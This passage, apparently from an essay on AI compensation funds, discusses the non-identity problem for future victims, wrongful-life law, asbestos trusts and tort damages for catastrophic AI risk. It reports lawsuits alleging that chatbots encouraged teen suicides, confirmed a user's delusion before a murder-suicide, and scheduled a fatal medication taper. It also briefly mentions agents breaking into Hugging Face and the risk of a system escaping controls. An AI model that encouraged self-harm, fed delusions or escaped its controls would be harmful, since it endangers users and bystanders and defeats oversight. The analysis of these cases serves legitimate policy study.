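A village water supply would also serve people who have not been born yet. Some of them may live with dangers that today's AI developers created, so they seem to have claims too. But the decisions that endanger future people also affect who those people will be, which complicates their claims.

### Four groups of people

Children who are already born have the same kind of claim as adults because developers endanger them just as much, though a trustee may have to manage their money.

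Some future people will be born whatever companies and governments decide about AI. A child now in the womb will probably be born whether or not a company releases its next model, and the release can leave her worse off than she would otherwise have been. But this group is small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that even a split-second delay before conception would probably result in a different child, because a different sperm cell would reach the egg. A technology that changes people's jobs, travel and evenings at home will soon affect the timing of almost every conception.

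Most people born later will therefore exist only because AI developed as it did. Suppose the girl in Azerbaijan grows up and marries a man who returned to the village after AI replaced him as a translator in Baku. Their daughter, born in 2040, would not exist if people had developed AI more slowly or carefully.

Finally, some people will never exist if a catastrophe kills everyone who could have been their parents.

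A person has no claim for the extinction risk that AI developers took before she existed, because extinction then would have prevented her birth but could not have killed her. If developers are still taking such risks during her lifetime, she bears them like everyone else and has an ordinary claim. The case is harder when developers create a danger before she is conceived and it threatens her afterwards.

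### Parfit's argument

The philosopher Derek Parfit set out this difficulty, the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his examples, a community chooses an energy policy that makes it somewhat richer but involves burying nuclear waste. Centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation, which gives thousands of people a disease that kills them at about 40. Their lives are still worth living, and none of them would have existed if the community had chosen the safer policy.

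An AI model could play the part of the waste. Suppose that in 2030 a company releases a model that anyone can download, and copies circulate for decades. In 2075 a group uses one to design a virus. The daughter catches it and survives with permanently damaged lungs. Applied to her claim against the company, Parfit's argument goes like this:

1. The release changed who met whom and when couples conceived their children.
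2. Without the release, the daughter would therefore never have existed.
3. Her life is worth living, even with damaged lungs.
4. Someone whose life is worth living is no worse off than if she had never existed.
5. A company owes a person compensation for an act only if the act made her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
6. So the company owes the daughter nothing for the release.

Premises 1 and 2 are hard to deny over long periods. Parfit asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways or cars. Some philosophers reply that the same person could have come from a different egg and sperm, but it is hard to believe that if your father had never met your mother, his child with someone else would have been you.

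Premise 3 could fail for some people. If a small group used AI to keep everyone else in servitude, some lives might be worse than no life at all. The company would then have harmed those people even in the ordinary sense of making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. This assumes that we can compare a life with never existing, which the philosopher David Heyd denies. McMahan, in *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, suggests that money could sometimes make such a life worth living, for example by paying for an expensive therapy.

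The daughter's life isn't like that, so most philosophers who want to defend her claim attack premise 5.

### Harm without being worse off

In *Intergenerational Justice*, Meyer (2008) adds a threshold test to the usual comparative test of harm. An act also harms someone if it causes her to fall below a certain level of well-being, even if she would never have existed without it. Under this test, the company owes the daughter $40,000 if her damaged lungs put her below the threshold and treatment costing that much would bring her up to it.

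The drawback of this reply is that somebody has to set the threshold. It might be enough to live on, a decent life, or equality with other people, and the choice determines who gets paid. A rich woman with the same damaged lungs may get nothing if the threshold is low, because her life is still well above it. A high threshold may leave billions of people below it for reasons unrelated to AI, and a fund would then have to work out how much of each person's shortfall developers caused.

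Elizabeth Harman avoids the threshold by holding that an act harms someone if it causes a bad state such as pain, disease, disability or death, whether or not it makes them worse off overall. Shiffrin takes a similar view of the man whose arm was broken by the gold cube. Both the daughter and the rich woman would have claims for the harm to their lungs.

But a heart surgeon also causes pain and a wound, and we don't think he owes his patient compensation for them if she needed the operation to survive. A critic can say the daughter's illness is like the wound, because she could not have had her life without the release. The comparison isn't perfect, since surgeons operate for the patient's sake and the company did not release its model for the daughter's.

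Winterbottom (2012) argues in *Corrective Justice, Harm, and Reparations for Historical Injustice* that the duty to repair wrongful harm depends on a comparison with how the person would otherwise have fared. If he is right, Meyer and Harman may have described something bad that happened to the daughter, but not a harm that compensation repairs. They could answer that a fund should give her the health of someone without the disease. That would settle the amount, but it would no longer return her to Nozick's baseline, because she would not have existed without the release.

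### Wronging someone without harming her

James Woodward argues that an act can violate a person's rights without making her worse off. He gives the example of a ticket agent who refuses to sell Smith a plane ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the agent still wronged him. Similarly, the company might have violated the daughter's right that others not endanger her without sufficient reason. It doesn't matter that she was not yet alive, because someone who plants a bomb with a hundred-year fuse violates the rights of the people it kills, even if none of them was alive when he planted it.

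Parfit objected that someone who is glad to be alive may not regret the act that led to her existence, so we might treat her as having waived any right the act violated. Another objection concerns an enslaved couple who cannot escape. Any child they have will be enslaved, and everyone has a right not to be enslaved, but it seems wrong to blame the couple for having a child.

A defender of rights could limit the complaint to cases where people profit unfairly at the expense of those who come later. This would excuse the enslaved couple but not a company that earned money from a dangerous release. But if AI makes later generations far richer than we are, it is harder to say we exploited them.

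Rahul Kumar starts from what people can legitimately expect of one another. On this view, anyone who will live among downloadable models has reason to want developers to take precautions, and a company that culpably fails to take them wrongs whoever ends up in that position. But this particular daughter would not have existed if the company had taken the precautions, so it is unclear whether she has reason to want them.

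Woodward and Kumar also give a fund no obvious way to set the payment. In the case of the suspended pupils, the Supreme Court allowed at most a dollar when the violation of a right had caused no loss. If the daughter's lungs don't count as a loss, a fund that followed the same rule might pay her no more than that.

### Whoever our descendants turn out to be

Caspar Hare's account of how we can harm future people relies on the fact that one description can fit different people. If a club replaces a short treasurer with a tall one, its treasurer is taller than last year, although nobody has grown. Similarly, the release made the village's inhabitants in 2075 less healthy than its inhabitants in 2075 would otherwise have been, even if those would have been different people. Hare therefore rejects the assumption in premise 5 that we must compare one particular person's situation with and without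 the act.

Parfit had considered this idea and found no familiar moral principle that would support it. The idea is a natural way to think about duties to "our descendants", since a safety official wants fewer people to be ill, whoever they turn out to be. It fits compensation less well, because paying the daughter would not repair anything she lost. A will can leave money to "my grandchildren" before any of them exist, and a fund could name its beneficiaries in the same way, but this doesn't show that the fund owes them the money.

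Herstein (2009), in *Historic Injustice, Group Membership and Harm to Individuals*, relies on groups instead of descriptions. He argues that a lasting harm to a community also harms members whose identity the community has shaped, and that the value of being alive doesn't cancel this harm. If AI helped to kill off the Khinalug language, a child born later into a Khinalug family might have a complaint, even though she owes her existence to the same changes. According to *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, however, Heyd holds that appealing to groups doesn't avoid the non-identity problem. Even if Herstein is right, his argument wouldn't help the daughter with her medical bills, because damaged lungs are not a communal loss.

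Melinda Roberts, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, questions what follows from premise 2. Suppose that just before the release, the chance that this particular daughter would be born was one in a trillion. If the company had not released the model, her chance would have been about as small, but if she had still been born, she would have had healthy lungs. Her prospects were therefore slightly better without the release, so Roberts concludes that the release did make things worse for her.

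This is ingenious but hard to turn into a payment. Suppose the illness costs the daughter ten years of life. If the company pays for worsening her prospects in 2030, it owes her for a trillionth of ten years, which is worth far less than a cent. If it pays for the full ten years, it is comparing her life with one she almost certainly would not have had.

### Duties that give nobody a claim

Many philosophers conclude that an act can be wrong even if it isn't bad for any particular person. Under total utilitarianism, for example, we should make the sum of well-being as large as possible, whoever enjoys it. On that view, the dangerous release was wrong if a safer one in 2030 would have led to equally many but healthier people.

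Such a view has a well-known problem, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. It implies that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people if the huge population had more total well-being. Other theories avoid this conclusion but have problems of their own.

Impersonal duties don't answer the argument about compensation, because someone can believe that the release was wrong and still accept all six steps. Someone who destroys an ancient cave painting that nobody owns may have done something terrible without owing anyone damages. Similarly, an impersonal duty would give governments a reason to forbid the release, but it would not give the daughter a claim to compensation.

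David Boonin goes further and accepts that an act like the release does not wrong people who would never have existed without it, as long as their lives are worth living. He thinks we resist this conclusion because a choice that leaves people badly off usually also leaves them worse off than they would have been, and we forget that non-identity cases are different. Roberts answers that philosophers have kept this difference in mind for decades and still think it would be wrong to use up resources that future people will need.

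Boonin's view doesn't excuse reckless AI development, since a dangerous release in 2030 also endangers people who are already alive. If he is right, the company owes the daughter nothing for the release itself, but it may still owe her for what it did, or failed to do, after she was conceived.

### Compensation withheld from the parents

Philosophers who write about reparations for slavery have developed an argument of this kind, which accepts all of Parfit's premises. *Inheriting rights to reparation* (Butt 2013) quotes an example from Bernard Boxill. Tom and Beulah win their freedom from slavery and then have a daughter, Eulah, who would not have existed without slavery. After Eulah is conceived, the government still owes her parents reparation but refuses to pay, so she grows up in poverty. This refusal is a fresh wrong, and her existence cannot depend on it because she already exists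 when it happens.

George Sher makes a similar argument, which assumes that parents with more money generally provide more for their children. For compensation, both versions have a clear advantage over the other replies because they need no new theory of harm. Eulah was worse off than she would have been if the government had paid.

Suppose that in 2026 developers exposed both parents of the daughter born in 2040 to a 1% risk of death, and that they owe each parent $100,000 but pay nothing. If the developers had paid in 2027, the couple would have led different lives and probably had a different child, so the daughter can't complain about refusals to pay before her conception. She can complain about later refusals, because with $200,000 in 2040 her parents could have sent her to a better school or moved closer to a hospital.

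Cohen (2009), in *Compensation for Historic Injustices*, accepts this argument but limits what children can claim to the gains in welfare that the wrongdoer unjustly denied them. If a quarter of the $200,000 would have gone to the daughter's benefit, she has lost $50,000. Her parents still have their own claims, and if developers pay them early enough, the money may still reach her. A payment in 2065 would come too late for her childhood schooling.

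Butt explains why a late payment may have to be larger than a prompt one. In one of his cases, a hit-and-run driver injures a woman who is about to study medicine. If the driver paid for her treatment at once, she could start her course. He doesn't, so she takes a worse job, and he now owes her for the lost career as well as the treatment.

The daughter has a claim only if her parents had one to begin with. If people who escape injury are owed nothing, nobody withheld anything from her parents.

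The debt must also already have been due. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people receive a share of the gains if things turn out well. If superintelligence makes nobody rich until 2060, developers were not withholding a share in 2040, so the family's poverty in the meantime gives the daughter no claim against them.

Finally, the developers must have been able to pay. They could not have produced $820 trillion in 2040. If they could have paid at most $61 per person and refused, they withheld $122 from her two parents, and her quarter of that is about $30.

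A fresh wrong could matter much more in the case of the daughter's damaged lungs. Butt describes a man who secretly sabotages his neighbour's fire extinguisher. He commits a further wrong each day he leaves it broken, and if the house burns down he may owe far more than the price of an extinguisher. A company that released a dangerous model in 2030 might similarly have a continuing duty to warn people, help track down copies and pay for defences against engineered viruses. If it could have done these things after 2040 and didn't, its failure may have caused the damage to her lungs. She would have existed either way, so the company can't use Parfit's argument as a defence.

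### How far the claim passes down

Suppose the daughter marries someone whose parents were also exposed and unpaid, and they have a child in 2070. If developers still refuse to pay, they are withholding $50,000 from each of the child's parents. If a quarter of the total would have gone to the child's benefit, the child has lost $25,000. On the same assumptions, a great-grandchild loses $12,500 and the generation after that $6,250. Each generation's claim depends on a new refusal to pay after its members are conceived, and each claim is smaller than the last. Sher accepts that the need for compensation shrinks with time.

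Butt thinks this lets wrongdoers off too lightly. He imagines that A injures B and owes her £10,000 for years of pain. B asks for the money on her deathbed so that she can leave it to her daughter, C, but A refuses and B dies. Butt argues that A now owes C the £10,000, because she would have inherited it if A had paid just before B's death.

This choice of date answers a common doubt about inherited claims. Janna Thompson points out that nobody can know what earlier generations would have done with their money, which they might have gambled away or given to someone else. But a woman who receives a payment on her deathbed has little time to spend it, and her will or the law usually shows who would get it.

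On Butt's view, a debt can grow but never shrink. If every couple has two children and the children always marry the heirs of other unpaid claimants, each descendant inherits a claim of $100,000. At 3% interest, that claim grows to about $1.9 million in a century. The world economy might grow as fast, but it would be strange for a person born in 2126 to be owed that much because her great-grandparents were once in danger and then lived to old age.

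Other writers doubt that such claims survive for so long. *The Inheritance-Based Claim to Reparations* accepts that the descendants of slaves might have inherited a claim, but argues that it fails because of doubts about its size, what to subtract and who owes the money today. In *Reparations Reconstructed*, Wheeler (1997) argues that we can't reasonably apply the idea of compensation to wrongs that are generations old. Herstein notes that American courts dismissed claims by slaves' descendants against financial companies, partly because too much time had passed.

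Some of these doubts would be weaker for AI, because people can keep records now. Governments know roughly who was alive in 2026, and the leading developers are few and well known. If a developer goes bankrupt, however, nobody may be left to commit a new wrong by refusing compensation. Butt suggests that a wrongdoer's heirs should pay his debts out of what they inherit, and a firm that takes over an AI company's assets could have to do the same.

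Children have much more secure claims than remote descendants. Meyer likewise thinks the non-identity problem matters little for victims' direct descendants but more for later generations. A fund could reasonably recognise the claims of children whose parents it should have paid and set a time limit on the rest.

### Children who sued over their own births

Courts have faced the non-identity problem in suits for "wrongful life", in which a disabled child argues that she would not have been born if a doctor had done his job. In Turpin v. Sortini (1982), a specialist in California had failed to notice that a girl was deaf from a hereditary condition. Her parents, unaware of the condition, had a second daughter, who was also deaf and who sued. The California Supreme Court would not award the second daughter general damages for having been born deaf instead of not at all, because it saw no rational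 way to compare the two. But it let her claim the extraordinary costs of her deafness, such as special teaching and hearing equipment. Courts in New Jersey and Washington State have also allowed wrongful-life claims.

Most courts have refused to compensate people for having been born. In *Williams v. State*, New York's highest court rejected a claim by a child who complained of having been born out of wedlock. The court was less concerned about the difficulty of measuring her damages than about the lack of any legal concept of such a wrong. In *Harriton v. Stephens* (2006), a doctor had failed to diagnose a pregnant woman's rubella. She would have had an abortion had she known, and her daughter was born with severe disabilities. The High Court of Australia rejected the daughter's claim. Justice Crennan held that the doctor could not have owed the daughter a duty of care, because the law did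 not recognise the damage she claimed (Caldwell 2010).

In a similar German case that Stolker describes, the supreme court also rejected the daughter's claim but accepted her mother's claim for the extra costs of raising her. The money could still reach the daughter through her mother. If the doctor had refused to pay after the court's decision, the daughter would have had the same complaint as Eulah.

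The girl with damaged lungs in 2075 should have an easier time in court than these children, because her illness came from a virus and not from the circumstances of her conception. If a car built in 2030 has faulty brakes and injures a child in 2045, a court would hardly let the manufacturer argue that building the car had affected when her parents conceived her. This doesn't refute Parfit's argument, but a compensation fund needn't be stricter than the courts. Proving that a particular company caused the girl's illness would probably be a bigger obstacle than the non-identity problem. *Causation and Compensation for Intergenerational Harm* (2020) finds both problems in gene editing, where a mistake can injure people born generations later.

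Turpin is the more useful model for a fund. The fund could pay for treatment, equipment and care when an AI disaster leaves someone disabled, without deciding whether that person would have existed if developers had been more careful.

### People who never exist

If AI kills everyone in 2030, a daughter who would have been born later will never exist, so she can't lose anything or have a claim to compensation. If possible people could be owed compensation for not existing, every couple that used contraception would owe it to a child they never had.

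Most people think it is wrong to create a child whose life will be miserable but permissible not to create a happy one. Some philosophers find this inconsistent, because if a child's future misery is a reason not to create her, future happiness should be a reason to create her. Roberts answers that a loss of well-being matters morally only if it happens to someone who exists. The miserable child's suffering therefore counts, but the happiness missed by a child who is never created does not.

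Even critics who reject this answer have not shown that the never-born are owed compensation. If happy lives are good in themselves, extinction would be far worse than the deaths of eight billion people. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the reachable universe could support about 10³⁵ biological human lives. Losing that many lives might be an overwhelming reason to prevent extinction, but it would be an impersonal reason, like those in the cave painting case.

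A fund could not compensate people who are never born. If extinction happens, they won't exist to receive the money, and if it doesn't, the people who are born won't have lost their lives. Setting aside equal shares for 10³⁵ possible people would only take almost everything from the living.

### What a fund could set aside

The argument about withheld compensation gives a fund a strong reason to pay living people promptly, because children whose parents are paid in time have no complaint that compensation was refused. But some people born later will have claims of their own, because developers may still be endangering them or an old model may injure them.

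One way to provide for future generations is to invest part of the sample fund of $488 billion. About 132 million babies are born each year. Suppose that number stays the same and investments earn 3% a year after inflation. If about $173 billion stayed invested, the fund could pay $39 each to everyone alive today and every newborn forever. People alive today would each get $22 less than the $61 they would receive if the whole fund were divided among them.

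That would be too generous to later generations if the danger ended in 2050, since people born afterwards would not be exposed. It would be better to pay children at birth only while developers still impose a risk, and to collect the money from the companies imposing it at the time. At $61 per baby, this would cost about $8 billion a year. The payment should also reflect the remaining danger. If a risk of 1% has fallen to 0.5% by the time a child is born, her full claim is $50,000 instead of $100,000.

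Bostrom and colleagues suggest a comparable rule for digital minds: anyone who wants to create one must first set aside enough money to give it an adequate quality of life. Developers could likewise be required to put the coming year's birth payments into a trust before they train more dangerous systems. If the payments are large, the trust should hold them until the child grows up, so that parents can't spend the money and have less reason to have children for the income.

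A smaller reserve would still help people injured by an old model after its developer has disappeared. It could follow Turpin and cover their medical costs without paying everyone born in the meantime.

The fund could also spend money on reducing the danger to later generations, for example by storing protective equipment or keeping vaccine factories ready. It wouldn't need to know who will be born or whose parents were exposed. If such a factory is still working in 2075, it could protect the daughter's lungs, which would be worth more to her than $39 at birth. A cash reserve helps nobody if everyone dies, so the case for spending the money on prevention is stronger when the remaining risk of extinction is larger.

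## People already harmed by AI and people only exposed to catastrophe

Money a fund saves for 2075 can't go to people AI has already harmed. Some of them have lost a child, some have lost income, and some have found fake sexual images of themselves online. The girl in Azerbaijan has so far lost nothing she would notice, yet the claims of people in her position come to about $800 trillion at a 1% risk of extinction. If both groups draw on the same $488 billion, whoever runs the fund has to decide whom to pay first.

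### Deaths that families blame on chatbots

In 2025, Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They say ChatGPT encouraged him. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI denies the allegations and blames his "misuse" of the product.

Some of the families live abroad. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who also died by suicide, filed their case in San Francisco. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that they want damages and limits on children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies that it is safe. A couple in China also sued OpenAI over the death of their daughter Wan Bowen, a software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for stopping her medication and that she died days after finishing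 it. No court had ruled on their allegations when City News Service published *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

A company can at least argue that these people chose to use its product, but it can't argue that about Suzanne Adams. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. Both estates are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that in April 2026 a federal judge let the son's case continue alongside the mother's because whether a chatbot caused a suicide is a different question from whether it caused someone else's death. If the allegations are true, Adams's position was the closest to the girl's, since somebody else's use of AI put her in danger without her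 agreement.

In January 2026, Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, agreed to settle with Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide. The company and its co-defendants, including Google, also settled four other cases. In *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, Duffy (2026) could not find out the terms, so a fund can't use these settlements as a guide to how much to pay.

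Families who haven't settled with Character.AI may find little money left, because the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the first court filings listed possible liabilities from lawsuits as one cause but didn't address what would happen to the people suing. In December, the company announced that it would sell its app for $24.7 million in cash and license its technology to Disney for $20 million, if a judge approved (CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*). At $10 million per death, the combined $44.7 million would cover four deaths, even if no other creditors were paid.

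Disney had meanwhile hired 66 of the company's 86 employees. It expects to pay them $180 million over three years, about four times what the two sales would raise, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, a Swedish report. Much of an AI company's value can leave with its staff, and the company's victims can't collect that part.

Governments may also compete with families for what remains. Eight state attorneys general announced lawsuits against OpenAI on a single day in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). If states win large penalties from a company that can't pay everybody, the people it injured get less. The UN commission that handled claims from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait gave individuals priority over governments, and courts or a compensation fund could do the same.

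### Pirated books, deepfakes and lost jobs

Many people have lost something because of AI without being wronged. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that anyone who succeeds in a crowded profession gains from other people's disappointment. He thought the losers had no right to be spared that disappointment unless the winner had used fraud, treachery or force.

The largest AI settlement so far rests on a similar distinction. In Bartz v. Anthropic, authors sued Anthropic for training its models on their books. The judge held that the training was lawful but that downloading millions of books from pirate websites was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the books when the settlement received final approval in July 2026 (Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement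 Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026)).

Suppose Anthropic pirated one novelist's book and bought and scanned another's. Under the settlement, the first novelist gets about $3,000 and the second gets nothing, although the resulting chatbot competes equally with both. The settlement therefore pays for how Anthropic obtained the books, not for any income authors lose to AI. Some writers think the real injury is that their work was used to train a competitor. Someone who wants to pay the second novelist for that injury needs to explain why a machine's learning is different from that of human novelists, who also learn from books they have bought and who few people think owe damages for it. The difference may be the scale of the machine's learning.

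Some authors also objected that the sum was too small. A trial could have led to damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it could also have gone badly for them. The judge thought the objectors had not weighed those risks realistically (The Indian Express, *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*). About 350 authors opted out, some of them hoping to win more on their own (Los Angeles Times, *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors*, 2026).

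Intimate deepfakes are a much clearer wrong. Someone who makes a fake sexual image of a classmate and shares it has wronged her even if nobody believes it is real. Under the version of the DEFIANCE Act that the US Senate passed in January 2026, she could sue him for $150,000 without proving how much she had lost. But he may be anonymous, or a 15-year-old with no money, in which case she would need to collect from the company that supplied the tool. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, expect American courts to disagree about when a developer has to pay for other people's misuse of its model.

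Young workers who can't find jobs are at the other extreme. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen in the jobs most exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update, they put these workers' employment 19% below that of their peers but found no widespread displacement.

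Economists disagree about the cause. Interest rates rose and technology companies ended a hiring boom around the time chatbots became popular. The 2025 paper still finds the gap when it leaves out technology companies and compares workers within the same firm. This is good evidence against some other explanations, but a firm short of money may cut its junior programmers before its junior receptionists for reasons unrelated to AI.

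Even if an employer hires fewer beginners only because AI does their work, the employer has not wronged them by Mill's test. The beginners may still deserve help. A government can pay for retraining or unemployment benefits because people need them, and O'Keefe and colleagues want windfall money to help displaced workers. But covering such losses could easily use up a compensation fund. Ten million workers who had each lost $50,000 would have claims of $500 billion, more than the sample fund.

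### Four ways to rank the claims

Suppose AI developers have wrongfully caused 1,000 deaths, and each family has a claim of $10 million. Eight billion people each have a claim of $100,000 for exposure to a 1% risk of extinction, and the fund holds $488 billion. The table leaves out the family members' own claims for exposure.

| Rule | Each bereaved family | Each exposed person |
|---|---|---|
| Same amount for every claim | $61 | $61 |
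| Proportional to the claim | $6,100 | $61 |
| Proportional, with injuries weighted 100 times | $609,000 | $60.92 |
| Injured people first | $10 million | $59.75 |

Under the proportional rule, a family that had lost a child would get about as much as a writer who had two books pirated. Paying the families in full would cost everyone else $1.25 each.

The equal losses rule from the earlier claims problem comes close to paying the injured first. It cuts every claim by about $99,940, leaving each family with about $9.9 million and each exposed person with $59.76. The rule seemed unfair between two countries whose risks were 1% and 1.25%, but it is easier to defend here because the families' claims are a hundred times larger and don't depend on a disputed forecast.

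There are other reasons to put injured people first. Their losses are certain, while the girl will probably lose nothing. They often need the money soon, to pay for treatment or replace a dead parent's wages. They are easier to identify than all eight billion people exposed to catastrophe. They also face the same risk of extinction as everyone else, so a bereaved mother has the girl's complaint as well as her own.

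But $1.25 is a small price only because the example has few deaths. With 48,800 deaths, paying the families in full would empty the fund, and people who were only exposed would get nothing for a danger the developers imposed on them. Weighting the injured people's claims avoids this, since some money always remains for everyone else. Somebody still has to choose the weight, though, and nothing in the example favours 100 over 50 or 1,000.

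The two groups often needn't compete for the same money. An injured person can usually identify the company that harmed her, and that company should pay her from its ordinary income or insurance, so that she doesn't have to wait for a windfall that may arrive in 2060 or never. If the company is bankrupt, a separate fund that all developers pay into each year could compensate her. The windfall would then be left for people who have no injury to sue over. Priority between the groups would matter only if the fund for the injured ran out and its managers asked to borrow from the windfall.

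### Identified and statistical victims

Putting injured people first might also reflect a bias toward identifiable people. In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted the public's generosity toward a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation with its indifference to news that, without a sales tax, a state's hospitals will decline and slightly more patients will die. The girl is an identified victim, while the hospitals' future patients are statistical victims, because we can predict roughly how many will die but not who.

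*Identified versus Statistical Lives* (2015), a collection edited by I. Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal, asks whether this preference is ever justified. If it isn't, the people exposed to catastrophe seem to have a much stronger case. A 1% risk to eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, compared with 1,000 in the example. One defence of the preference is that a person who will certainly die has more at stake than any of a hundred people who each face a 1% risk. Daniels thinks people can reasonably disagree about how much this matters.

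The psychological evidence is also less clear than it once seemed. In an experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), people who had just earned $5 gave $2.38 on average after reading about one hungry girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the study with about 1,000 people and found no such difference.

The debate in philosophy is mostly about whom to save, though, and compensation doesn't save anyone. Giving the girl $61 instead of $59.75 doesn't make her any safer, so the 80 million expected deaths are a reason to spend money on prevention, not to take the $1.25 from a bereaved family. If $10 billion of safety research lowered the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point, it would prevent 80,000 expected deaths, which would be a much stronger reason to give the families less.

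Even so, the money for this research should come out of the exposed people's part of the fund, because the research would benefit them but would not make up for a death that has already happened.

Bias is more worrying among people already harmed. Newspapers have written about Adam Raine, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never find out that AI was involved. A fund that paid whoever came forward would miss such victims. The fund could reduce the problem by requiring companies to report incidents and by looking for victims itself.

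Some critics of AI companies think talk of extinction makes the public forget people like the Raines. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

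This is good evidence that a person can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about a fund because, unlike worry, $488 billion is a fixed amount. The experiments also measured what people thought just after reading headlines, not how a legislature with time for only one AI bill would use that time.

### How courts and trusts divided asbestos money

Asbestos lawsuits set injured people against exposed people for decades. Courts in Britain and the United States turned away some healthy workers, as in Rothwell, but many others still filed claims. From the 1980s, courts in Massachusetts, Chicago and Baltimore put the claims of people who had no impairment on inactive lists. These claims did not expire, and a worker who fell ill could revive his claim.

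In Amchem v. Windsor (1997), the US Supreme Court rejected a settlement that would have covered both people already sick from asbestos and people only exposed to it. Asbestos companies and a team of lawyers had negotiated it for everyone who had been exposed to the companies' products and hadn't yet sued, perhaps millions of people. The sick wanted "generous immediate payments", while the healthy needed a fund that would keep up with inflation and still have money if they fell ill decades later, so the same representatives could not bargain for both. The Court also doubted that any notice could reach people who didn't know they had ever breathed asbestos. A settlement with AI developers would have the same problems, so the injured and the exposed should have separate representatives, and nobody should treat an exposed person's silence as agreement.

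Paying the first claimants too much can leave little for later ones, as happened with the Manville trust. Johns-Manville, a leading asbestos manufacturer, went bankrupt in 1982, and a trust for its victims opened in 1988. The trust paid early claimants in full and had almost run out of money by 1990. After a reorganisation in 1995, it paid later claimants 10% of the value of their claims, and from 2001 only 5%.

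Congress tried to prevent this in 1994 with section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code. A company with asbestos liabilities can transfer them to a trust and free itself from further lawsuits. In return, the court must appoint someone to represent future victims, at least 75% of the present claimants who vote must approve, and the trust must be able to treat present and future claims in "substantially the same manner". Trusts do this by estimating all the claims they will ever receive and paying everyone the same percentage of their claim's value. In 2011, the US Government Accountability Office found that this percentage ranged from 1.1% to 100% across trusts, with a median of 25%.

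An AI fund could copy this for injuries. Suppose it has $25 billion and its managers expect 10,000 wrongful deaths over 30 years, each with a claim of $10 million. If it pays claims in full, the money runs out after 2,500 families and the other 7,500 get nothing. If it pays 25%, each family gets $2.5 million. Forecasts for AI would be much less reliable than forecasts for asbestos, where doctors know roughly how many exposed workers fall ill. Starting with a low percentage would be sensible, because the fund could top up earlier payments if fewer people are injured than expected, but would find it hard to recover money that families had already spent.

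A trust also needs an income. Asbestos manufacturers had factories and customers to provide one, and section 524(g) requires that a trust be entitled, in some circumstances, to take over most of the company's shares. Shares in Character.AI would be worth little now that most of its staff have left. Section 524(g) also covers only asbestos, so it would not protect a teenager who discovers next year that one of Character.AI's chatbots has injured her.

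A fund can fairly postpone the claims of people who have not yet been harmed only if they can claim later. It could therefore postpone claims over AI disasters that would leave survivors, but not claims over extinction.

### Damages for a near miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to make developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. Courts could add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have done far worse. On top of ordinary damages, which cover the plaintiff's loss, the developer would pay for the expected harm from disasters so large that nobody could collect for them, because the victims would be dead, the courts would have collapsed, or the company would be bankrupt.

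Weil gives an example in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. A system injures someone, and it turns out that releasing it carried a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001% chance of killing everyone. Those risks amount to 100 and 8,000 expected deaths. At $10 million a life, the extra damages come to $81 billion.

The sum should also depend on how often such gambles lead to a lawsuit. If the company could expect ten cases like this one, each award should be only $8.1 billion. If there was only a 1 in 10 chance of any case, the award would have to be $810 billion to deter the company equally. Weil would also award more of the damages in cases where preventing the small harm would have helped prevent the large one. A chatbot that gives bad advice about medication is a poor candidate for these larger awards. The agents that broke into Hugging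 Face are a better one, since controls that stopped them might also stop a more capable system from escaping.

Juries would have to estimate these risks with the help of opposing experts. Weil would ask juries what the developer should have believed when it released the system, as in the case of Smith and his pistol. He thinks their estimates needn't be accurate as long as the errors aren't biased in one direction, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average.

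Paying the award is a bigger problem. Weil says liability insurance coverage now tends to be limited to around $10 billion, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that a company can't pay more than it has. An $81 billion award would deter a company worth $20 billion no more than a $20 billion award would. Weil therefore also discusses making insurance compulsory.

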